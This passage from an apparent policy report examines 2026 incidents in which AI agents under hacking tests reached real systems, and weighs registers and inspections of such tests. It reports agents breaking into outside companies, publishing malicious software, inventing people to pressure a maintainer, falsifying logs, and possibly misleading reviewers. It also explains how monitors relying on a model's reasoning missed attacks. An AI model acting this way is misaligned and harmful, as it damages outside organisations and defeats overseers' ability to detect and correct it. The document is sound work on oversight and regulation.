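| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software in a public library for about an hour. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. |
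| Internal research model | It broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. |

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had checked the connection properly before testing or watched the runs closely enough to notice it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's wider security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

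Anthropic now blames the models more than it did at first. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models appeared to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It still believes that properly sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents.

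In a letter on 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether the three known incidents were the only ones. He also wrote that nothing in the company's response to Congress suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later. It had found the incident in August, but its 31 August update discussed only the original three from its own testing. Anthropic may still have been checking the facts or contacting the people affected. But the incident supports Casar's criticism, because it happened in January, went unnoticed for about seven months, and was found only because Anthropic was preparing for an outside review.

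### Meta's short disclosure

Irregular's mistake also affected Meta. On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and, citing an unnamed source, reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems.

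Irregular, the contractor, told Meta about the incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Irregular linked it to the problem Anthropic had disclosed, and said the model had not escaped a sealed environment or used sophisticated techniques. It also said no issues remained open, but outsiders had little information to check this because Meta did not name the victim or say which systems the model had entered.

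Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking about the company's containment, its ability to detect unusual activity and how it decided to reduce safeguards during tests. Meta attributed the technical error to Irregular, but that does not answer her questions, because Meta was responsible for deciding where to test its model and how closely to supervise the work.

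### Unauthorised actions at the UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem, because it deliberately gave the models internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. As in the developers' own tests, the usual hacking filters were off. AISI ran a fictional hacking challenge 122 times with seven models.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that models took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

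On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response, but the unauthorised actions had already gone on for up to three days. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch these tests as they ran.

The institute accepted much of the blame. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and errors in some instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without breaking the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

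AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and contacted others affected before it published its account in early August. Anthropic says it will investigate with AISI, and OpenAI promises to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

### Causes and detection compared

| Tester | How models reached outsiders | What first revealed the problem | Time before the tester knew |
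|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Previously unknown software flaws | Hugging Face's monitoring | 9 days from the first break-in |
| Anthropic | A contractor's open connection | A search of old records | About 3 months for the April case and 7 for January's |
| Meta | The same contractor's error | A notice from the contractor | Not disclosed |
| AISI | Internet access granted deliberately | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days |

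OpenAI's case was the hardest to prevent technically, because nobody can patch a flaw they do not know about. But its staff had several chances to stop the tests before the attack, and needed only to recognise that agents were repeatedly getting outside their limits. That information was spread across the company and did not reach the people deciding whether to resume the tests.

The failures at Anthropic and Meta arose between the developers and a contractor they shared, Irregular. Anthropic assumed that Irregular's test environment was sealed, but an error by Irregular connected both competitors' models to the open internet. Sharing a contractor also helped, because Irregular could recognise the same fault at both companies. OpenAI's public disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's own disclosure probably helped bring Meta's case to light. Developers that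 have not searched their records may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

Difficult or impossible tasks contributed to the problems in at least three of the four organisations. ExploitGym had 198 unsolved tasks, some of AISI's instructions were wrong, and several of Anthropic's models turned to the internet after failing to reach their fictional targets. Testers can reduce this risk by checking that each task has a legitimate solution, although AISI's experience suggests this will not eliminate it.

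### What the testers changed

- **OpenAI** shut down the research model and removed the shared software service from its test environments. It also paused some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
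- **Anthropic** temporarily stopped hacking tests and introduced a system that blocks suspected escape attempts and alerts a person. Outside testers must now verify that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, check that the tasks are solvable and monitor the runs live. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision.
- **AISI** is building tighter network controls and live monitoring. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is checking past tests for incidents that it missed.
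- **Irregular** said it was preparing guidance on running such tests securely, while Meta said it was investigating.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule most directly addresses the decision of 27 June, when staff understood what had caused the alert but let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to pause the test if the system had rated the alert as severe.

Monitoring may be less dependable when it relies on a model's own explanation. Anthropic tested one of its new systems for reviewing records afterwards and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it classed the targets as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's live blocking system did catch the behaviour.

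Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks. METR had access to records beyond the incidents, and employees had permission to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. This access is much broader than in the six-day review at OpenAI, but METR has it only because Anthropic agreed.

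## What would have to be registered: a site, a model or an experiment?

Depending on what a government register lists, all four organisations whose tests went wrong in 2026 could have been on it without the government knowing anything about those tests. A register of companies might have included OpenAI but left out the contractor Irregular. A register of released models would have left out at least two of the models that broke into real systems, because they were internal research models.

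The select agent programme starts from a list of named organisms and toxins, and biologists have argued about that choice for years.

### Why a list of names tracks danger badly

In 2010, Casadevall and Relman published a detailed critique of the list. One problem is that microbes do not fall neatly into species. The anthrax bacterium owes much of its virulence to two small rings of DNA. Similar rings turn up in as many as 7 per cent of environmental samples of a close relative, *Bacillus cereus*, and some *B. cereus* strains have caused a disease like anthrax. The list can also be too broad. A weakened strain of a listed species stays under the rules until a scientist persuades the government to exclude it, and the experiments needed to make that case may have to follow the same rules.

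Danger also depends on the potential victims. Smallpox was a much less effective weapon when most people had immunity from vaccination, and polio, which is not on the list, would become a more effective one if countries eradicated it and stopped vaccinating. Similarly, a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous to organisations with out-of-date software, so nobody can judge how dangerous it is by examining the model alone.

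Lists may also lead people to relax about whatever is missing from them, and researchers to move to unlisted work. Casadevall and Relman found 1,049 papers on anthrax toxin and only 171 on the bacterium's protective capsule. Scientists could study the toxin in an unlisted strain without a capsule, but every strain with a capsule was on the list. The gap may instead reflect greater interest in the toxin, which has possible medical uses. But if the rules explain even part of the gap, AI companies might similarly keep their models just below a registration threshold.

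Casadevall and Relman wanted to cut the list to a handful of agents that nearly everyone considers dangerous. A more ambitious alternative is to regulate dangerous properties instead of named agents. A committee of the National Academies examined this in 2010 and concluded that nobody could predict an organism's danger from its DNA with the certainty that regulation requires. Some of the criteria for listing an agent, such as whether a treatment exists, are not in the DNA. The committee thought a "yellow flag" database, marking worrying sequences for extra caution, was feasible, but did not recommend building one because it had not weighed the benefits against the costs.

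The list has therefore survived partly because the obvious replacement depends on predictions that nobody can make.

### Controlling experiments instead of organisms

The select agent programme already controls a few restricted experiments by type. CDC received 113 requests for permission from 2014 to 2021, according to figures that IAPS cites. Only 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and CDC denied eight of those. The denials suggest that the category includes work officials want to stop. Since the other 93 requests fell outside it, scientists seem either to find its boundaries hard to judge or to prefer to ask.

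The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies this approach much more widely. It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The definition has two parts:

- The research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one.
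- The research could also seriously harm society, for example through an uncontrolled outbreak.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both parts of the definition. If a project only might produce one of the outcomes, an independent review body must first check that the planned work will not meet the definition.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy replaces earlier federal policies on risky research but leaves the select agent rules alone, so the United States now uses both approaches. The White House had missed its original deadline for the new policy in 2025 (Reason, 2025).

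A rule based on consequences requires someone to predict them. Here the lead researcher does so first, stating in writing whether the project fits the definition. To guard against mistakes and dishonesty, the review body may audit up to a quarter of each year's statements that a project is not dangerous, and researchers whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

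Both provisions would suit AI testing, but the main penalty would not. Violators can lose federal research money for up to five years, and the leading AI companies do not depend on research grants. Biology has a similar gap, because federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The new policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it.

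A regulator could define a hazardous AI test by its set-up, because testers know before starting whether the safeguards are off, whether the model can run commands and whether its task is to break into something. This gives them an advantage over virologists, who have to predict what an experiment will produce.

### What IAPS recommended in 2023

The IAPS study, published in December 2023, remains the most direct attempt to apply the select agent programme to AI. It draws on existing research and interviews with three former CDC officials with inspection experience.

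IAPS mainly recommended licensing the development of high-risk AI. Most licensing applies when a company wants to sell or widely use a product. The select agent programme also covers research, because handling the pathogens and toxins is itself dangerous. IAPS thought developing AI might be dangerous too, since thieves could steal a model before its release. It also mentioned a more speculative danger, that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own during training. It wanted licences only for the highest-risk models, to avoid stifling innovation or entrenching the largest companies.

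IAPS cited the programme's suspensions and revocations up to 2016, the denied experiments and the favourable opinions of all three interviewees as evidence that licensing works. The suspensions and revocations show that inspectors found serious violations, but not that licensing prevented accidents. The interviewees' opinions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all three had worked for the regulator, although one had since moved to a laboratory that it inspects. She still thought registration was necessary, but said a researcher at the laboratory faced a year's wait for it.

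The study's strongest warnings were about checklists, which work badly when a danger is extreme, uncertain or changing quickly. They are better suited to familiar hazards with known remedies, and inspectors need less expertise to use them. A company could also train its model to pass a published test, so IAPS advised regulators to keep their tests secret and change them often.

IAPS preferred Canada's broader licensing system, in which research laboratories must explain how they will manage the risks of their work, including those from newly engineered organisms. Canada also keeps a list of especially sensitive agents, which account for only 0.2 per cent of the regulated work. However, IAPS recognised that assessing each case is difficult if nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, and that regulators might then need to pause development. One interviewee added that CDC officials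 feared being held liable for their own risk assessments, whereas with a checklist they could say the laboratory should have followed it.

Events since 2023 have tested several of the study's premises:

| Premise in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| AI can be dangerous during development | Confirmed, since models broke into outside systems during tests |
| Strict rules may have to wait for a "warning shot" | The 2026 incidents provided one |
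| Governments struggle to hire AI experts | Partly overtaken, since Britain's AISI now tests leading models, though its own containment failed |
| US policy on engineered pathogens is limited to federally funded work | The definition is now broader, but the limit remains |
| The main danger of an evaluation is that publishing it would help bad actors | Overtaken, since running evaluations caused harm |

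The study's treatment of evaluations is its most outdated part. IAPS saw evaluations as a condition of a licence and did not consider that some might need a licence themselves. The study's example of a checklist test was Machiavelli, a benchmark it described as scoring a model's responses to a standard set of prompts. Asking a model fixed questions is much safer than giving it a command line and telling it to break into a network.

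IAPS's adaptation of the yellow flag has held up better. It suggested that evaluators record behaviour that tends to come before something dangerous, and watch for it in later models. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May 2026 were of this kind.

### Four things that a register could list

Registering developers is the simplest option. It gives the government a company to hold responsible for every model and test, including those the company never makes public. It misses contractors and government testers such as AISI, unless the law names them too, and the government would learn little about what a company is doing in any given week. How well it works over time depends on how the industry develops. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that rising training costs could leave a few large companies that are easy to identify. But more efficient methods, or cheap ways to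 improve existing models, could let many smaller organisations build powerful systems.

Registering computing sites would be closest to the select agent programme's registration of rooms. It suits the training of very large models, which takes so much computing power that data centre owners may notice it. It suits testing much less well, because a single hacking test may need only a few machines and the data centre's owner may not know what a customer is running on them. Testers can also switch machines easily, so a register entry could be out of date by the time an inspector read it.

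**Models.** *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database of the most capable models and cites the select agent programme as one precedent. Developers would not need a licence, but they would have to report each model's size, training data, computing power, security and test results, and check the entry twice a year. Companies that failed to register a model would pay a fine based on their turnover, and customers would have to verify that a model was registered before using it.

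Registering models would help a government follow the industry, but developers would register a model only before its public deployment. OpenAI never planned to release the research model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so that model would not have been on the register and would have had no customers to check.

Even if a government required registration earlier, it would still have to decide which models count. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure in advance, but the same amount produces a more capable model as methods improve. Measured capability is closer to what matters, but the developer may have to run the dangerous test to find out whether the model needs to be registered.

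A model's capability can also change after it is measured. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable than it is alone. Further training can undo precautions. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

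A register could instead list dangerous tests. It would cover unreleased models, contractors and government testers, and the regulator would learn of the danger before it arose. It would miss accidents during ordinary work and any test that a company disguised as something else. Defining dangerous tests by their set-up should stay useful for longer than a computing threshold, but the definition would need updating because new kinds of dangerous test will appear. Developers run so many tests that each entry would have to cover a series of runs with the same set-up.

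### One test under each option

Suppose a developer in California wants to measure an unreleased model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. The model runs on the developer's own machines. A contractor in Virginia has built the test environment on servers it rents in Ireland, so the Irish servers carry out commands that the model sends from California. The contractor has accidentally left an internet connection open.

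| What the register lists | Who registers | What the US regulator knows before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The Californian company | That the company may run tests like this |
| Computing sites | The owner of the Californian machines, and the Irish data centre only if the rules reach it | Where the model runs, but perhaps not where its commands take effect |
| Models, before public release | Nobody yet | Nothing |
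| Models, before testing starts | The Californian company | That the model exists, and its size or expected abilities |
| Hazardous tests | The Californian company, which names the contractor | Which model, which safeguards are off, where the servers are and who is watching |

The dangerous fault is an open connection in Ireland, in an environment run by a company in Virginia. Only the register of tests would link that environment to the model in California. Even that register would not show the open connection, but the regulator would know whom to ask about it.

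The law would also have to specify who files the entry. If it required only "the tester" to register, the developer and the contractor could each assume the other had done it. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar misunderstanding about internet access. A clearer rule would put the duty on the organisation that decides to run the test and make it name everyone else involved. Anthropic would then have registered the tests it ran in Irregular's environments, and AISI would have registered its own.

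### Two objections to registering AI

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that registration criteria may not correspond to risk. They discuss proposals to prevent biological weapons by registering or licensing large language models. Smaller models of other kinds can also be dangerous. One designed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours. A register of large language models would have omitted it while including many harmless chatbots.

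Guha and colleagues also doubted that language models gave would-be attackers much more than Wikipedia did. More recent evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biosecurity tasks as those with only the internet. But another trial, with 153 people, found no significant improvement in how well they completed laboratory tasks. The same kind of model can therefore pose very different risks depending on the task, which supports the objection to registering models by type.

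The objection has less force against a register of hazardous tests. If the law listed tests of poison design, the register would cover a small model that designs poisons but not a harmless chatbot. But Guha and colleagues also warn that registration could produce too many entries, be evaded, and undermine independent evaluation, and these concerns still apply. An academic who wants to test a company's model has fewer staff to fill in forms than the company does, so the entry should be short and the list of tests narrow.

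Carpenter and Ezell raise a different problem in examining whether AI could have something like the US system for approving drugs, in which a company must test a product and the regulator then decides whether it can go on sale. That system works partly because a drug is a stable, identifiable molecule, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who all took the same thing. With AI, it is unclear how much a developer or user must change a model before it counts as a new one, or whether a regulator can learn much about the next version from an incident with the current one.

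A register of tests partly avoids this problem, because a test has an organiser, a start date and a particular version of the model, even if the developer changes the model the following week. But drug trials are also hard to hide, since hospitals, funders and outside scientists all know about them. An AI company can run a test with only its own staff watching, so a register of tests makes it clearer what must be registered but gives up some visibility. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods and experience with other rules to solve some of these problems, and they do not claim that AI approval is impossible.

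### Which option fits best

The hazardous test is the best trigger for registration, but the register should list more than tests. A select agent certificate covers an organisation, its agents, its rooms and its activities. An AI entry could similarly list the organisation that runs the test as legally responsible, and record the model and servers as details.

For hacking, the duty could apply whenever three conditions are met:

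- The model can run commands on a computer.
- It lacks the safeguards that the developer would use for the public.
- Its task involves breaking into systems or exploiting software flaws.

These conditions should apply to training as well as evaluation, because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training runs. The conditions appear to fit the tests at all four organisations, but that is only modest support, since it is easy to write a definition that fits past accidents. The regulator would need to be able to add new kinds of test quickly to avoid the complacency that Casadevall and Relman feared. Developers could also have a general duty to register any other test they think could cause similar harm, much as Canada supplements its list with a broader licence.

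This choice makes sense only if companies can group their runs into a manageable number of entries and register again only when they make a substantial change, such as a much more capable model or weaker containment. The regulator must also be able to find tests that companies leave out, perhaps by auditing a sample of those they describe as harmless, as the gain-of-function policy allows. Finally, hazardous tests must remain a major source of the danger. If the next serious incidents come from employees' everyday use of unreleased models, a register of tests will miss them, and registering developers will look like the better choice.

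## Could an inspector tell whether an AI test is safely contained?

A register of hazardous tests would list who is running each test, on which model and on whose machines. An inspector would then have to find out whether the model could escape the test environment. Part of this is easier than in a pathogen laboratory, since it takes seconds to check whether a computer can reach the internet. It is harder to check for escape routes that neither the company nor the inspector knows about, but that the model may find.

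### What an inspector could examine

| Feature | What an inspector could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Try to reach an outside address from every machine the model can use, and list every service those machines share | The model may exploit an unknown flaw |
| Access to model weights | Check which people and machines can read the file | Someone may already have made a copy |
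| Staff permissions | Compare the people who can start tests or switch off safeguards with the people who should be able to | An authorised person may make a bad decision |
| Activity logs | Match a sample of records against separate network records | Agents may falsify records on machines they control |
| Emergency shutdown | Set off a harmless alarm without warning and time the response | Staff may misjudge a real alarm |
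| Contractor agreements | See who has to verify the isolation, then ask for the results | Developer and contractor may share a false belief |

The network check works only if it is run from the right machines. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the open connection was on the machines that the model reached during the exercise, so an inspector who tested only the developer's own computers might have found nothing wrong.

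For weights, an inspector would mainly check whether a model or an intruder in the test environment could reach the file. Anthropic says that it ran its hacking tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. An inspector could test that claim by trying to reach those systems from the test machines. It is harder to confirm that a company has made a model inaccessible. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but an inspector could verify this only for the copies that OpenAI disclosed.

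Checks on permissions should cover software settings as well as people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the kind of failure such a check could catch. An inspector would only have to compare the settings in use with those the company had approved, without judging how dangerous the model was.

An inspector should trust an AI test's logs less than a laboratory's freezer inventory, because the agents being tested may be able to falsify them. During the Hugging Face attack, agents found a way to make the logs show a different command from the one they had run. In one trial, the logged command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this kind of falsification in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. These were all small, obvious experiments, and they seem to have been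 aimed at the test's automatic scorer rather than a human investigator. But the reviewers could not rule out subtler falsification, so an inspector should ask for records from equipment that the agents cannot reach.

### What standard would the inspector apply?

A biosafety inspector can compare a laboratory with published guidance. At BSL-3, for example, the inspector can check that air flows from the corridor into the laboratory, as it should. The guidance draws on decades of experience with how microbes spread, and a well-maintained safety cabinet that contains anthrax this year will contain the same anthrax next year.

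The AI developer Anthropic modelled its 2023 AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more capable models. Those precautions mainly addressed theft of the model's weights and misuse of released products, so they offer an inspector little help in judging whether a test run with the product's safeguards off is safely contained.

The developer also writes the levels. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But an inspector needs a standard that the company cannot change alone, just as a laboratory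 cannot redefine BSL-4 when its work starts to qualify.

For test environments, the closest equivalents in 2026 are the rules that companies adopted after their own incidents. Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed, check that the tasks are solvable and monitor the runs live. OpenAI requires staff to pause a test after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that it is a false alarm. An inspector could ask for proof of each of these steps. The company rules resemble the rules on inactivating pathogens that the US government added in 2017, which require laboratories to have evidence that their methods work. Both sets of rules have the same weakness, which is that they were written in response to failures.

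A standard for AI would also need an expiry rule. AISI mistakenly kept relying on a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models. An inspector's approval should therefore apply to a particular environment and to models up to a stated level of ability, and should lapse when the company wants to test a stronger model.

Anthropic wants testers to stage a supervised escape attempt before the test begins. This is probably the most informative check available, but one attempt in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence that the test is safely contained. Anthropic built a copy of the misconfigured test in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software, and ran other models in it. Two newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, a single trial would show no harmful action 70 per cent of the time, and an inspector would need nine independent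 trials to bring the chance of seeing none below 5 per cent.

A similar warning comes from the internal research model that stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the test from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that they may do so more often than the company believes.

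### Would inspection have prevented the 2026 incidents?

A connection check would very probably have revealed the fault behind Anthropic's and Meta's incidents if someone had run the check while the fault was present. It would have required no special knowledge of AI.

Reading the exercises carefully might have prevented some of the damage even with the connection open. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In another exercise, a document told an imaginary firm's staff to install a software package that did not exist in the public library. Mythos 5 published its malicious software there under that name. Anyone could have looked up both names beforehand. Anthropic also found that none of the instructions told the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

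OpenAI's case is much harder because no checklist would have included the previously unknown flaw that its agents exploited in July. But an inspector could have questioned the design, in which supposedly isolated agents shared a service for installing software. Wijk and colleagues understood that this service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could leave messages there with only the basic permission to install software. An inspector who asked what the "isolated" machines shared might have found this channel without knowing about any flaw. OpenAI might have replied that the agents needed the software, and the inspector might have accepted that.

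The earlier warnings would have given an inspector a better chance. By 5 July, OpenAI had three warnings, from May, June and July, but different teams knew about them. Someone with the right to see all three could have asked why OpenAI thought one repair would be enough. But OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, so an inspector would have had only two days to hear about the problem and object. A rule requiring outside approval before a restart would have made more difference than a visit. It still might not have stopped the attack, because the inspector could have made the same misjudgement as OpenAI's leaders.

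AISI had chosen to connect the models, so a network check would have found that the connection matched the test plan. Select agent inspectors faced a similar problem with live anthrax, when laboratories followed procedures that did not work. An inspector would have had to challenge the plan itself to catch AISI's error, which takes far more expertise than checking a connection.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic thinks sealed environments would have prevented its own incidents, which is compatible with the researchers' view because its models did not need to find a new way out. Inspection is well suited to failures like Anthropic's, but a clean inspection report will be much weaker evidence of safe containment if failures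 like OpenAI's become the norm.

### How many records would an inspector have to read?

An inspector who arrives after a test has to work from its records. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, and in six of them a model had broken into real systems. If an inspector had picked *n* of those runs at random, each of the six would have had an *n*/141,006 chance of being picked, so the chance of picking at least one would have been about 1 − (1 − *n*/141,006)<sup>6</sup>.

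| Runs in the sample | Chance of including at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 15,400 | 50% |
| 45,000 | 90% |

At an hour per record, one person would need more than 22 years of full-time work to read 45,000 records. An hour may be too little, because each run with a break-in involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The estimate also assumes that the inspector would recognise a break-in when reading about it.

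Anthropic instead searched its records with AI and found three incidents within two days. The search missed the fourth because it left out a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. No sample from the list of runs it searched, however large, would have included that incident, so an inspector would have to check how a company compiled its list before sampling from it.

The company's second search covered about 481 million records. Software first flagged the 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. An inspector could test a company's search more rigorously by adding disguised records of known break-ins and counting how many the search flagged.

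Sampling works much better on environments than on runs, because an open connection is present in every run that uses the environment, even if very few of those runs end in a break-in. If one environment in ten had an open connection, an inspector who checked 22 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, and each check might take minutes.

### How often would someone have to look?

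Select agent laboratories are reviewed every three years, which would be far too infrequent for AI tests. About six and a half weeks passed between the first sign of trouble at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. One visit on a random day every three years would have had about a 4 per cent chance of falling in that period, and a yearly visit about 13 per cent. Even if a visit had fallen in that period, its findings might have been out of date within days, because OpenAI replaced the shared service between 5 and 7 July.

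**Unannounced visits** would help, perhaps more than they do in laboratories. A company that knew an inspector was coming could show them a well-contained environment and run its riskier tests in another. These visits would require little travel, because the inspector could log in remotely, choose a running test and check what it can connect to.

**Resident inspectors** from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work full time at nuclear power plants. An inspector based at an AI company could see alerts as they arrived and attend the meeting where staff decided whether to restart a test. OpenAI's case seems to have needed that kind of access.

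Anthropic already has a similar arrangement voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

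Resident inspectors would make sense at a handful of large developers but would be wasteful at a contractor that runs a few hazardous tests a year. An inspector stationed in a San Francisco office might also learn little about servers that the contractor rents abroad.

**Continuous access to logs** could cover those places. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. A live feed to the regulator would reduce the reliance on that party to keep and review the evidence.

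The regulator's feed could consist only of outgoing network traffic. A fully sealed environment should send nothing to the internet, so any traffic would justify a telephone call. This check would have exposed the fault at Anthropic and Meta without anyone having to interpret a model's reasoning. It would have worked less well at OpenAI, where the shared service could legitimately download software, and hardly at all at AISI, where the models were meant to be online.

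A sensible regime would use the feed for sealed environments, put resident inspectors at the largest developers and carry out unannounced checks elsewhere. It would also require a new check whenever a company changed the environment or brought in a more capable model. Inspectors could still use the three-yearly visit to review contracts, training and staff permissions, which change more slowly.

### What outside reviewers have managed so far

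No outsider has published a full inspection of a developer's test environments, but METR has examined related questions with increasing access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, which suggests that competing developers will accept the same reviewer, at least when participation is voluntary.

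The lightest kind of review uses only documents. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

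A review of Anthropic's safeguards shows that someone who sees a company's confidential evidence can reach a less favourable view of its safeguards than the public could, even without a visit. The review did not test whether any environment was sealed. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

Deeper access has brought heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Facts about whether a test machine can reach the internet should be much less valuable to competitors, so a containment inspector might be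 able to publish more. A government inspector could also report the confidential parts to the regulator.

The review at OpenAI came closest to an investigation of a containment failure. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the reviewers about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers raised concerns about what this selection might have missed, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

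Wijk and colleagues then checked whether these records were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to find the run that had produced each one. They estimated that the records covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. An inspector could use the same method at any company that keeps two separate sets of records, rather than taking the company's word for what it has handed over.

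The reviewers could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not experiment on the research model, which mattered most, because OpenAI had locked it away as a sensible precaution. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which a containment inspector would most want to assess. OpenAI separately hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

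There were far too many records for the three reviewers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 worth of free access. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

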